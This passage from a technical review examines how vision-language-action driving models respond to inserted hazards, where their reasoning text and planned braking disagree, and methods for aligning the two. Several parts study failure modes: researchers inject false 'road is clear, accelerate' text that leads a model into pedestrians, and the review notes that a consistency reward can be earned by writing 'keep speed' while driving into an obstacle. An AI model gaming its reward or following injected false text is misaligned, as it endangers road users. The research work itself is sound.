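| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 1.1 | 0.1 → 2.4 |

Even in the best result, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian on PhysicalAI-AV, 62.01 percent of plans are unsafe. With 1,045 scenes, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. When both of the model's plans hit something, showing it the pedestrian lowered its average speed at contact from 21.3 to 12.5 km/h. That reduction could make injuries less severe or less frequent, but *P* does not measure it.

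AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and the two world-action models hardly reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9 percent of AutoVLA's plans changed by less than 5 centimeters on average across all four look-ahead times.

Some results would look better than they are without a comparison to the original plans. On NAVSIM at 2.0 seconds, Alpamayo 2's plans avoided the standing pedestrian in 52.0 percent of scenes, but its original plans, made without seeing the pedestrian, would have avoided hitting them in 43.4 percent. Many of those plans left the drivable area or hit something else, so the share of safe plans was much lower.

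The failure rate depends heavily on the look-ahead time. In tests of Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian on PhysicalAI-AV, the share of safe plans rose from 0.2 percent at 0.5 seconds to 5.1 percent at 1.0, 21.8 percent at 1.5 and 38.0 percent at 2.0. Some collisions at 0.5 seconds were physically unavoidable. At the longer times, hard braking could have prevented every collision with the inserted object.

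### What the Alpamayo models wrote about the hazards

In the vast majority of the PhysicalAI-AV scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the text from both Alpamayo models changed to mention the pedestrian and give an instruction to slow down or stop. But the planned path usually included too little braking, which is a reasoning-to-action error.

Many of these errors would still pass a test that compares only the direction of the speed change. If the trace reads "slow down" and the car slows from 30 to 20 km/h before hitting the pedestrian, the text and path agree under VLADriveBench's rules. To count such errors, a tester has to check whether the braking in the path is hard enough for the hazard described in the text.

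The two Alpamayo models also differed in how hard they braked, even though they described the pedestrian similarly. Alpamayo 1.5 described the standing pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60 percent of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56 percent. In the last half second of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was 13.0 km/h slower than in its original plan, while Alpamayo 2 was 7.7 km/h slower.

With inserted cars, the text itself was often inadequate. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24 percent. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, which is reasonable behind a moving car but not enough behind a stopped one. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models learned in training to treat vehicles ahead as moving. The models may still have detected that the car was stopped in some of the other cases, because a one-sentence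 trace can mention a car without saying whether it is moving.

The paper does not report how often a correct trace and an unsafe path occurred together in the same scene. A tester who knows the separate rates for the same scenes can calculate a minimum for how often both occur. For example, if a hypothetical 90 percent of traces call for slowing and 62 percent of paths are unsafe, both must be true in at least 90 + 62 − 100 = 52 percent of scenes.

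To test whether the text affected safety, the team paired the original or edited images with the trace from either scene, using a look-ahead time of 2.0 seconds. Showing the model the object appeared to improve safety most. A trace about yielding to a pedestrian had much less effect when the images showed no pedestrian. When the object was visible, the trace from the edited scene led to safer paths than the trace from the original scene.

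Stronger wording helped Alpamayo 1.5 somewhat. When the team replaced the model's trace with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately, the share of scenes without a collision rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half of the scenes. For Alpamayo 2, none of the five replacement texts changed this share by more than 2.6 points.

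Theodoridis and colleagues also hid the trace from the action expert on 300 unedited scenes. This moved the path by an average of 0.89 meters for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 meters for Alpamayo 2. Changing only the random numbers from which the action expert starts moved the paths by 0.68 and 0.69 meters, respectively, so hiding the trace affected Alpamayo 2's path less than ordinary random variation did. Manalu and colleagues found almost no effect when they deleted Alpamayo 1.5's trace, but unlike Theodoridis and colleagues, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

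### Better benchmark scores and weaker reactions

ReCogDrive and SimWAM released a model from each stage of training. ReCogDrive's language model first learned from driving examples. The full model then learned to imitate human drivers and was finally trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded high NAVSIM scores. SimWAM went through only the last two stages.

The table compares each version's score on ordinary NAVSIM scenes with its safety change in percentage points, for a look-ahead time of 2.0 seconds. It covers the 1,762 scenes with the car traveling below 20 km/h, because at higher speeds the safety change was close to zero for every version.

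| Version | NAVSIM score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, driving examples | 84.1 | +2.38 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | +0.85 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | +0.51 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | +0.45 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | +0.40 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

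The response to all three hazards weakened as the NAVSIM score rose. A model that brakes less readily may do better on ordinary scenes, where hard braking is rarely necessary and progress earns points. Choosing the version with the best NAVSIM score would therefore select the one that reacts least to a blocked lane.

Only two models support this pattern, and some of the changes are small. For standing pedestrians, ReCogDrive's safety change amounts to a net gain of about 88 safe plans in the first version and 11 in the last. The largest drop came between ReCogDrive's first two versions, which also differ in the part of the network that produces the path. A short round of extra training on edited scenes made ReCogDrive brake much more often, so the weak reactions are not permanent.

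### Whether the artificial objects explain the failures

A driving model might ignore an inserted pedestrian because the figure looks fake. Theodoridis and colleagues checked for this by running an ordinary object detector on the edited front-camera images, and it found the inserted object in 99.3 percent of the images that showed it. They also inspected 100 images for objects that wrongly appeared in front of or behind something else and found none, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate of such errors below 3 percent.

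A detector may recognize objects that a driving model does not, so a test with real obstacles is more convincing. The team chose 308 NAVSIM scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 meters ahead. They kept the image the same but changed the speed and past path given to the model so that the car seemed to be approaching the vehicle too fast. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which receive only a single image frame, produced no safe plans at 0.5 or 1.0 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1.0 percent of their plans were safe, although moderate braking would have been enough. At 2.0 seconds, 23 to 29 percent were safe.

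Artificial pixels can't have caused these failures, but the altered speeds may have contributed, because the training data rarely includes a car moving that fast so close to a stopped vehicle. The test also leaves out the Alpamayo models, which take several frames that would have contradicted the false speed.

### Painted hazards and small samples

Image-generating models can add hazards that are harder to build from 3D models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists to 66 German driving scenes. Gemini then judged whether the driving model's reasoning and path each responded appropriately, and whether the two were consistent with each other.

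The table compares Alpamayo 1.5 with three versions of the team's own planner, which differ in what their training rewarded.

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both, and they fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for path accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

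The paper describes the first planner's result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5. The percentages correspond to 5 of 66 scenes and apparently 3 of 65, a difference of two scenes. The 95 percent intervals, roughly 3 to 17 percent and 2 to 13 percent, mostly overlap. If the true rates were 7.6 and 4.6 percent, testing each model on a separate set of scenes would require about 1,000 scenes per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

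The choice of judge adds another uncertainty. Gemini judged the responses, but it also painted the hazards and provided the labels used to train the first planner's reward model, so it may favor that planner's way of reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the results "a directional signal" and do not present them as a measure of driving ability.

The low rates for all four models are better supported than how the models rank. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning responded appropriately to only about 17 percent of the painted hazards, while in ReactBench-AD it usually responded to an inserted pedestrian. The hazards, editing method and scoring differ between the two tests, so it isn't clear whether the model fails to recognize unusual hazards or the painted images confuse it. A rate measured with pedestrians isn't a reliable estimate for fires or falling cyclists.

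*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) used a similar editing method on a much larger scale. It tested seven planners on 3,181 edited nuScenes scenes covering 21 kinds of hazard. The planners' paths entered the hazard area in 78 to 92 percent of the scenes (82 percent for AutoVLA). In a manual check of 168 edits, 163 were acceptable, so bad edits can't account for rates this high.

However, the main results do not include how often the paths planned from the unedited images would have entered the same areas. The paper reports that the edits moved AutoVLA's path by an average of 1.97 meters. This shows that AutoVLA reacted to the edits, but not whether its path became safer. AutoVLA's 82 percent is also lower than its failure rates in ReactBench-AD, which were above 96 percent for every object at every look-ahead time. One likely reason is that ReactBench-AD always places the object exactly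 where the recorded car went.

Researchers can also do the opposite and remove real pedestrians from recordings, so that the original scene is the hazardous one. Theodoridis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that did this with nuScenes and NAVSIM images and found that planners rarely made a genuine attempt to avoid the pedestrians.

### Why none of these rates is a rate per kilometer

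All of these studies estimate errors per situation. They do not measure how often a car meets those situations, and their scenes are not a random sample of rare events. ReactBench-AD leaves out cars traveling faster than 40 km/h and scenes where an object would not fit. Luo and colleagues found that only 19 percent of their possible combinations of scene and hazard were suitable for editing. Fail2Drive's situations are deliberately unlike CARLA's usual ones.

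Ordinary recordings contain too few rare, dangerous situations to easily show how often the errors occur in them. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes for moments when a car was approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful. In 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, mostly vehicles parked at the curb, Alpamayo 1.5's plans entered the object's area in 2.50 percent of samples. In CARLA scenes where the obstacle blocked the lane, the figure was 58.1 percent. A tester who had only the recordings might conclude that the model almost always avoids obstacles.

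ReactBench-AD, ExceptionDrive and the test with painted hazards score a single plan in open loop, so the car cannot correct an early mistake. Cercola and colleagues let Alpamayo 1.5 replan in 24 scenes reconstructed in AlpaSim, with a stopped vehicle placed 40 meters ahead. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs without the vehicle to about four in five with it, an increase of 54 percentage points (95 percent interval, 33 to 75). Replanning evidently did not solve the problem, but they used simulation to isolate the cause of the failure and did not estimate how often real collisions would happen.

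A rate per kilometer would have to add up the contributions of many kinds of situation, including different amounts of time to react:

errors per kilometer = Σᵢ (situations of type *i* per kilometer) × (errors per situation of type *i*).

On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo 1.5 produces unsafe plans for a standing pedestrian in 62 percent of encounters if every encounter begins with the pedestrian 2.0 seconds ahead, and in 84 percent if encounters are spread evenly over the four look-ahead times. ReactBench-AD has no data for pedestrians who are visible five seconds ahead, which may be more common.

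The number of close encounters also depends on who is driving. A person who sees a pedestrian 50 meters ahead slows down early, so the recording never shows the car two seconds from the pedestrian at full speed. A model that brakes late gets into that situation far more often. Counting close encounters in human driving would therefore underestimate how many such a model will face. A tester could get a better estimate by counting how often a pedestrian first comes into view, then letting the model drive from that point in closed loop.

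## Tracing an error to unsafe vehicle behavior

A false statement in a reasoning trace can cause a crash only if it changes the planned path and the car follows that path for long enough. The car can also crash when the reasoning is correct but the planned path doesn't reflect it. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much time the car has left to avoid a crash.

### Stopping from 40 km/h

Suppose a car is traveling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 meters per second, and an obstacle is two seconds ahead. The distance is 22.2 meters. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, the car needs a steady deceleration of

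*a* = *v*² / (2*d*) = 11.1² / (2 × 22.2) ≈ 2.8 m/s².

If it brakes at only 2 m/s², it reaches the obstacle at

√(*v*² − 2*ad*) = √(123.5 − 88.9) ≈ 5.9 m/s, or about 21 km/h.

A delay of half a second uses up 5.6 meters before the braking starts.

| Braking starts | Deceleration needed | Impact speed at 2 m/s² | Impact speed at 2.8 m/s² | Impact speed at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.8 m/s² | 21 km/h | stops | stops |
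| After 0.5 s | 3.7 m/s² | 27 km/h | 20 km/h | stops |
| After 1 s | 5.6 m/s² | 32 km/h | 28 km/h | 21 km/h |

A plan with exactly enough braking hits the obstacle at half the original speed if the car carries it out half a second late.

Delays of this size are realistic. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a driving model that makes a new plan every half second, so an obstacle that appears just after one plan isn't accounted for until the next. Computing the plan adds to the delay. Cercola and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.30 seconds per round of planning when it generated six candidate paths each time. At 40 km/h, the car would travel 25.6 meters in that time and pass the obstacle before the plan was ready. Fewer candidates and faster hardware would shorten the delay. If a simulator pauses while the model computes, its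 results don't include this delay.

### An invented obstacle stops the car

In the first chain, the model hallucinates an animal on an empty road in its reasoning trace, the planner shortens the path, and the car slows down. The next plan starts from the lower speed. If the animal stays in the trace, the car may stop completely.

Alpamayo 1.5 failed all four trials on an empty suburban route, where its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, the car finished the route every time.

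The replacement removed the invented obstacles and also added an instruction to accelerate, so the trials don't show which change made the car move. Using a neutral sentence about staying in the lane would help separate the two effects. Four failures in four trials are also compatible with a true failure rate as low as 40 percent on that road. In addition, CARLA's graphics were unfamiliar to the model.

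A needless stop becomes dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a second car follows one second behind at 40 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 4 m/s², the second hits the first at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s² and the second still brakes at 4 m/s², they stay at least about 6.6 meters apart.

A separate object detector could interrupt this chain by checking for the animal. But a detector that can cancel braking will sometimes miss a real pedestrian and cancel braking that was needed. A safer rule would limit the car to gentle braking until the detector has had time to respond. In the 40 km/h example, if the obstacle is real, braking at 2 m/s² for half a second raises the deceleration needed afterward only from 2.8 to 3.0 m/s².

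Training a model to brake more readily can also make it brake unnecessarily more often. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that additional training raised AutoVLA's collision-free rate from 55.9 to 74.0 percent in an open-loop test on recorded observations, but the rate of unnecessary braking in matched control scenes also rose, to 12.8 percent.

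### A red light called green lets the car into the junction

In the second chain, the trace gives the wrong color, the planner stops braking and the car crosses the stop line. Whether the car can still stop in time depends on how long the mistake lasts. A car braking at 2.8 m/s² to stop at the line is moving at 27 km/h when it is 10 meters away. If a false "green" makes it hold that speed for a tenth of a second, it can still stop by braking at 3.0 m/s². After nine tenths of a second, it would need more than the 8 m/s² that Theodoridis and colleagues use as the limit for a passenger car on a dry road.

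For an error in the text to cause unsafe driving, the planner must also respond to the text. ORION often gets a red light's color wrong at close range, but its path hardly depends on what its text means. *Commit2Drive* (2026) found that ORION's stated decision on whether to yield matched the expert driver's in 49 percent of the frames evaluated, while its planned path matched in 80 percent. The weak connection between text and path may therefore prevent some crashes. Alpamayo 1.5 names the color correctly more often at close range, but its text influences its path more.

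A separate traffic-light detector could catch the error before the car reaches the line. Comparing successive traces could also do this, because a real light doesn't change from red to green and back within a second. The emergency brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues added to their model would be less useful here because it recognizes seven kinds of road user but no traffic lights. It also checks for obstacles only within 1.3 meters of the planned path, and crossing traffic may enter that strip too late for the brake to help.

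Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle on the road and told Alpamayo 1.5 at every step that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The model always stopped when it used the text it had generated itself. This was their closest test to a false "green" at a red light, which they did not try.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text | 95 percent interval for the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
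| Pedestrian in the center | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |

The researchers conclude that false text can override what the model sees when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when the obstacle dominates the view. The trials support this only weakly. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by one crash. Even the difference between the central pedestrian and the car could be luck, because a split this uneven would occur about one time in seven if both had the same crash rate. A car also differs from a pedestrian in ways other than visibility.

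These trials show that false text can make this model hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for, at least in CARLA. The researchers expect a smaller effect on familiar images. Theodoridis and colleagues also found that, in recorded scenes with inserted obstacles, Alpamayo 1.5 produced unsafe plans more often when given text telling it to accelerate or resume speed than when it used its own text. But both teams supplied the false text themselves. A model's own error may last only a few traces, so later plans could correct it.

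### A stopped car treated as moving traffic

In the third chain, the trace contains "keep distance" when the car ahead is stopped. A vehicle traveling at 40 km/h, 22.2 meters behind a car moving at the same speed, has a two-second gap and doesn't need to brake. If the car ahead is stationary, the vehicle must immediately brake at 2.8 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

This was Alpamayo 1.5's most common response to the inserted cars in ReactBench-AD, although the images contained evidence that the cars were stationary. Alpamayo's four frames cover 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h gets 3.3 meters closer to a stationary obstacle. At this distance, the obstacle's image grows by about 15 percent. A model that receives only one frame, such as ReCogDrive, has to infer the other car's motion from clues such as its position on the road.

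Correcting the reasoning text may not be enough to correct the planned motion. Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead in CARLA, first in line with the lane and then sideways across it. When the vehicle was turned sideways, the share of Alpamayo 1.5's traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters. Most plans at that range already braked almost to a standstill, so they had little room to get shorter. A test with the vehicle 20 meters away would be more informative.

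A model can also make this mistake without generating any reasoning text. The model built by Hiratsuka and colleagues outputs none, yet in their early tests most of the collisions it caused involved slower or stationary vehicles ahead. In 77 of its 300 AlpaSim runs, the first incident was a frontal collision, and in 64 percent of those collisions the last plan included no braking. So when Alpamayo outputs "keep distance" and hits a stopped car, the text may reflect the model's misreading of the scene without causing the crash.

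Their emergency brake avoids the question of whether the car ahead is stopped. A detector measures the gap *d* repeatedly, and a program calculates the closing speed *c* from up to one second of measurements. It then computes

*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c* and *a* = *c*² / (2*g*),

where 2.5 meters is the space to leave in front of the obstacle and 0.4 seconds allows for delay. With *d* = 22.2 and *c* = 11.1, *g* is 15.3 meters and *a* is 4.0 m/s². The system intervenes when *a* exceeds 3 m/s² and brakes 20 percent harder than calculated, at 4.8 m/s² in this case.

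The calculation needs at least six measurements, which take half a second at ten per second. If a pedestrian first comes into view 22.2 meters ahead, the gap shrinks to 16.7 meters before the system can react, and the vehicle then has to brake at about 7.6 m/s².

Adding the emergency brake reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150. Some of this gain may not carry over to new scenes, because the team tuned the brake on the same 150. In the first run with the brake, 12 scenes still had an at-fault collision. Six of them involved obstacles about 2 meters to the side that entered the monitored strip too late or not at all.

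The brake also led to more collisions. In the first run, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. This count overstates the danger if the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, as they did in the AlpaSim tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, because they could not have braked in response. Three scenes that the model had previously completed with full marks also ended in at-fault collisions.

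### A correct "stop" followed by weak braking

In the fourth chain, the text is right, but the planner turns it into the wrong motion. The word "stop" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so even braking at 2 m/s² in the 40 km/h example, which is inadequate, is consistent with the text.

*Commit2Drive* measured how often SimLingo's path matches its stated decision. The test used 9,620 frames from closed-loop runs and set the model's commentary to each of four decisions in turn.

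| Forced commentary | Plans that followed it |
|---|---|
| Stop | 29% |
| Slow down | 13% |
| Keep speed | 20% |
| Accelerate | 67% |

If each rate covers all of the frames, these figures show that the text has only a small influence on the plans. If the text had no effect and every plan fell into exactly one of the four classes, each plan would match one of the four commentaries by coincidence, and the rates would add up to 100 percent, compared with the actual total of 129 percent.

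Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *BENCH2ADVLM* that vague commands contribute to failures. They tested driving models that output text, using a second, general-purpose model to translate the text into steering, throttle and brake. When they let the driving model DriveLM add a speed to its command, its success rate on 220 CARLA routes rose from 9.09 to 12.52 percent.

A program could interrupt this chain before the car carries out the plan by comparing the planned deceleration with *v*²/(2*d*), the deceleration needed to stop within the distance *d* to the obstacle. The program would need *d*, which the trace usually doesn't give. Without such a check, the car will brake harder only if its next plan calls for it.

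### How replanning corrects or prolongs an error

The car that brakes at 2 m/s² when it needs 2.8 m/s² is traveling at 9.1 m/s after one second, with the obstacle 12.1 meters away. It now needs to brake at 3.4 m/s². A planner that responds to the remaining distance would brake harder and stop in time, but if the planner continues the car's recent deceleration, it would repeat the error in every new plan and the car would hit the obstacle at 21 km/h.

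Alpamayo 1.5 seems closer to the second kind. In their 273 recorded scenes, Cercola and colleagues found that the distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the stationary object. However, a good planner would not brake for most of these objects either, because they were parked at the curb.

Their closed-loop test is more convincing. They used 24 scenes reconstructed from recordings. In each scene, the vehicle ahead either drove on or stopped at a position it had occupied in the recording, so that the car had to brake to avoid it. When the vehicle stopped, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the runs in which the vehicle drove on, but still hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes. When the researchers gave the path generator the vehicle's exact position and guided the generator toward a stop, there were no collisions.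 The model could therefore generate a hard enough stop but didn't do so on its own.

A related test placed a stationary vehicle 40 meters ahead. Of the 18 scenes that the model drove without a collision when the lane was empty, 13 ended in a collision after the vehicle was added, even though each new plan gave the model another chance to avoid the crash. At the relevant replanning steps, the stationary vehicle was 8 to 24 meters away, and a deceleration of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

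An invented obstacle can have a similarly lasting effect, because a planner that continues the car's recent braking may keep slowing after the text is correct again. This could help explain the standstills on the suburban route, although no one has tested it there.

Unsafe behavior can also arise between plans. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' system, the car follows each plan as a schedule of positions until the next plan is ready. When the emergency brake slows the car, it falls behind schedule, and a simple controller would speed up to catch up. Their system prevents this by recalculating the schedule from the car's actual position.

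Closed-loop scores alone don't show which step failed. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best combination, the driving model OmniDrive with LLaMA-3-8B as the translator, completed only 12.99 percent of the routes. With LLaVA-1.5-13B as the translator and the same way of choosing controls, OmniDrive completed 5.14 percent. Some failures therefore arose after the driving model produced its text, and the benchmark doesn't trace them to hallucinations or faulty reasoning.

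The same team also tested the models on two kinds of small robot vehicle on an indoor-scale track. Each robot carried out a command for half a second, took a new image and waited for the next command. OmniDrive completed 82 percent of its runs with one robot and 86 percent with the other. The routes involved simple lane following. A car at 40 km/h would travel 5.6 meters during each half-second command.

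### Attributing a crash on a public road

The closed-loop results above come from simulators and small robots. They show how an error could lead to a crash, but not whether one has done so on a public road. Finding that out would require crash investigations and manufacturers' records, which were not part of these studies.

To attribute a crash to one of these chains, investigators would first have to establish that the vehicle was using such a model and that the model was writing a reasoning trace at the time. The label "vision-language-action model" does not establish that a trace was written, since the model built by Hiratsuka and colleagues does not write one. Investigators would then need the camera images, the trace, the planned path and the commands sent to the brakes. They could check the trace against the images to see whether it was false, and check the path to see whether the planner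 had called for enough braking. They would also need a text replacement test, with the false sentence corrected, to find out whether that sentence caused the maneuver.

Radar or object-detection errors can make a car brake for a nonexistent obstacle without any language model involved, so reports of phantom braking in other driver-assistance systems are not evidence for the first chain.

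## Making the vehicle act on correct reasoning

When a model correctly writes "stop" but plans too little braking, the remaining problem is making the planned path match the text. Developers can change how the network connects the two, reward agreement between them in training, or add examples of hard braking to the training data. They can also constrain the path while the planner generates it, or check each plan before the car follows it.

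### Writing the evidence and the action in one sequence

*GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that generates its reasoning and its action as one continuous text. For each relevant object, the model writes the coordinates of a box around it in the image and physical details such as its distance and motion. It then states what each object requires of the car and combines these requirements into one decision. In the paper's example, one vehicle is stopped 15 meters ahead in the car's lane and another is in the lane to the right. The first requires braking and the second requires keeping clear on that side, so the model decides to stay in the lane and slow down.

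The action follows immediately. It consists of a gear, one of four types of motion and a few numbers:

- STOP has an endpoint.
- CRAWL has eight waypoints for irregular stop-and-go driving.
- CURVE has three points.
- CRUISE has a distance, a final speed and a sideways offset.

GRAVA uses a fixed formula to convert the language model's action into a four-second path. Unlike Alpamayo, it has no second network that could learn to plan something other than what the language model wrote. But the language model still has the images in its input when it chooses the action, so it can base the action on them instead of its own reasoning.

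Liu and colleagues kept the scene fixed and replaced reasoning that had led to a low score with reasoning that had led to a high one. The normalized driving score rose from 0.438 to 0.823, so the text clearly influences GRAVA's action. The size of the change is weaker evidence of how much the text matters in ordinary driving, because the team chose the reasoning traces by their scores and reports no paraphrase control.

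The table shows results from the team's own benchmark of blocked roads and other difficult situations. Key-object compliance measures whether the car passes the objects it should pass and waits behind the ones it shouldn't. The driving score also includes safety, progress and comfort.

| Text before the action | Reinforcement learning | Key-object compliance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 77.4 | 74.8 |
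| Coarse reasoning | yes | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Located objects only | yes | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Full reasoning | yes | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Full reasoning | no | 69.8 | 73.1 |

The paper's headline gains of 19.3 and 20.5 percent are relative, and equal 14.9 and 15.3 points. The model did worse with full reasoning but no reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning but no reasoning. The detailed reasoning text evidently helped little until the model had learned from the results of its driving.

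GRAVA can still choose the right type of motion but get the details wrong. Liu and colleagues examined low-scoring cases in which some sampled actions were much better than others. In most of these cases, the good and bad actions were of the same type but differed in details such as the endpoint or speed. A STOP action whose endpoint lies beyond a pedestrian matches the word "stop" but still causes a collision.

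The training text may also contain false reasons, because the annotation system starts from the recorded path and looks for objects that explain it. Huang and colleagues found that severe hallucinations were more common when the annotating model was given the path. GRAVA's annotation rules require every conclusion to trace back to a located object. This should exclude some inventions, but the system can still cite a real object that was not the reason for the path.

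Long reasoning also takes time. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s measurements, generating 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for a complete plan. GRAVA's text includes bounding boxes and distances for several objects, and the paper leaves more efficient reasoning to future work.

### Revising text and path together

A model that writes from left to right cannot go back and change "slow down" once it has begun to output a path that speeds up. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao et al., 2025) instead uses a diffusion language model, which starts from a form with blanks for the objects, an explanation, the maneuver and the waypoints. In each round, the model fills in some of the blanks and can use anything already on the form, including text that comes after the blank.

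The team compared this diffusion model with a left-to-right model trained on the same driving data. In one scene with a vehicle ahead, both wrote "slow down." But the spacing between the left-to-right model's waypoints grew from 1.2 to 4.7 meters, which means the car would accelerate. The diffusion model's path came to a stop after 1.3 meters.

On a set of difficult Waymo scenes, the weighted average agreement between the stated maneuver and the path was 80.1 percent for the diffusion model and 72.8 percent for the left-to-right model. The difference came entirely from speed, where agreement was 74.4 percent for the diffusion model and 59.7 percent for the left-to-right model. Agreement on steering was about 86 percent for both. On nuScenes, the diffusion model's overall advantage was only 2.3 points. The two models also have different base models, so the way they generate text may not account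 for the whole difference.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that the path followed the reasoning, because this design can also change the words to fit the path. A tester could separate the two effects by filling in the text fields, locking them and letting the model complete only the waypoints. Ma and colleagues do not report such a test. They report that the objects listed on the form agreed with the explanation in 98.2 percent of cases, but this compares one piece of text with another, so a phantom car that appears in both fields would count as agreement.

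The form originally had five blank tokens for the steering maneuver, and the model tended to pick a phrase long enough to fill them. It wrote "right lane change," the longest option, in 43 percent of cases, and agreement on steering was only 26.5 percent. The team solved this by adding a special token that lets the model remove unused blanks. Generation is still slow because the model needs many rounds to complete a form, and the team leaves speeding it up to future work.

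### Giving the decision a number and a fixed meaning

*Commit2Drive* describes a model that turns its decision into a commitment consisting of a speed decision (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target value. For "stop," the target is the stopping distance. For the others, it is the speed at the end of a three-second plan. At 10 m/s, "stop within 15 meters" requires braking at about 3.3 m/s², while "stop" alone could mean almost any braking rate.

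A lookup table converts the commitment and the current speed into a code for the planner. The code does not include the language model's internal state, so it can't carry a hidden second decision. However, the planner still receives image information by another route and could learn to ignore the code.

In an ordinary dataset, each scene has one recorded path, so the planner can learn to reproduce that path from the images alone and ignore the decision it is given. Commit2Drive uses a program to change the timing of the recorded path, creating a version for each of the other decisions. The program discards versions that collide with something or break a traffic rule, such as accelerating toward a red light. The same images then have several correct paths, and the planner needs the decision to determine which one to produce.

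Commit2Drive's stated decision and planned path disagreed in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 83.5 percent for MindDrive, the model it builds on. The 83.5 percent figure may overstate MindDrive's problem because it counts every confusion among the four classes. Counting only disagreements about yielding (stopping or slowing), the rates were 0.8 percent for Commit2Drive and 19.8 percent for MindDrive. Forcing a different decision gives clearer evidence of whether the decision influences the path. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced decision in at least 99 percent of frames, and MindDrive's in 27 to 30 percent.

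Removing the extra paths for other decisions raised Commit2Drive's mismatch rate from 2.0 to 25.0 percent. The rate rose to 15.0 percent without the lookup table and to 8.0 percent without the training terms that penalize mismatches.

Better agreement brought little clear improvement in driving. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.91 percent of the Bench2Drive routes, 9.3 percentage points more than MindDrive when the researchers ran it on their own computer, but less than one point above MindDrive's published result. Planning took about 14 milliseconds longer per step.

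The car's actual motion also differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames. *Commit2Drive* attributes this to replanning. If one plan commits to a stop and the next commits to keeping speed, each plan can match its own text while the car never stops. The commitment covers only speed, so it wouldn't prevent the car from steering left after the model writes "nudge right."

### Rewarding agreement

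Reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection without a new network design, but the result depends on what the reward checks. The *Alpamayo-R1* team tested three rewards on a small version of its model with half a billion parameters:

- The reasoning reward comes from a judge model, which compares the trace with a reference trace on a scale from 0 to 5. It checks whether the decision is the same and whether the causes are right.
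- The consistency reward is 1 if the speed and steering described in the trace match the path, and 0 otherwise. It does not check whether the trace is true.
- The safety reward penalizes unsafe paths.

| Training | Path error (ADE) | Reasoning score | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
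| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training with the reasoning reward alone improved the reasoning traces, but they matched the planned paths less often. Adding the consistency reward corrected this and brought the planned paths closer to the recorded ones. In one case, the supervised model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but it planned to stop halfway and stay there. After training with the consistency reward, the planned path included both the stop and the acceleration.

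The consistency reward alone did not make the paths safer. The rate of close encounters with other road users rose from 5.8 to 6.2 percent when the team added it, and fell substantially only with the safety reward. A model can earn the consistency reward by writing "keep speed" and then driving into an obstacle at constant speed.

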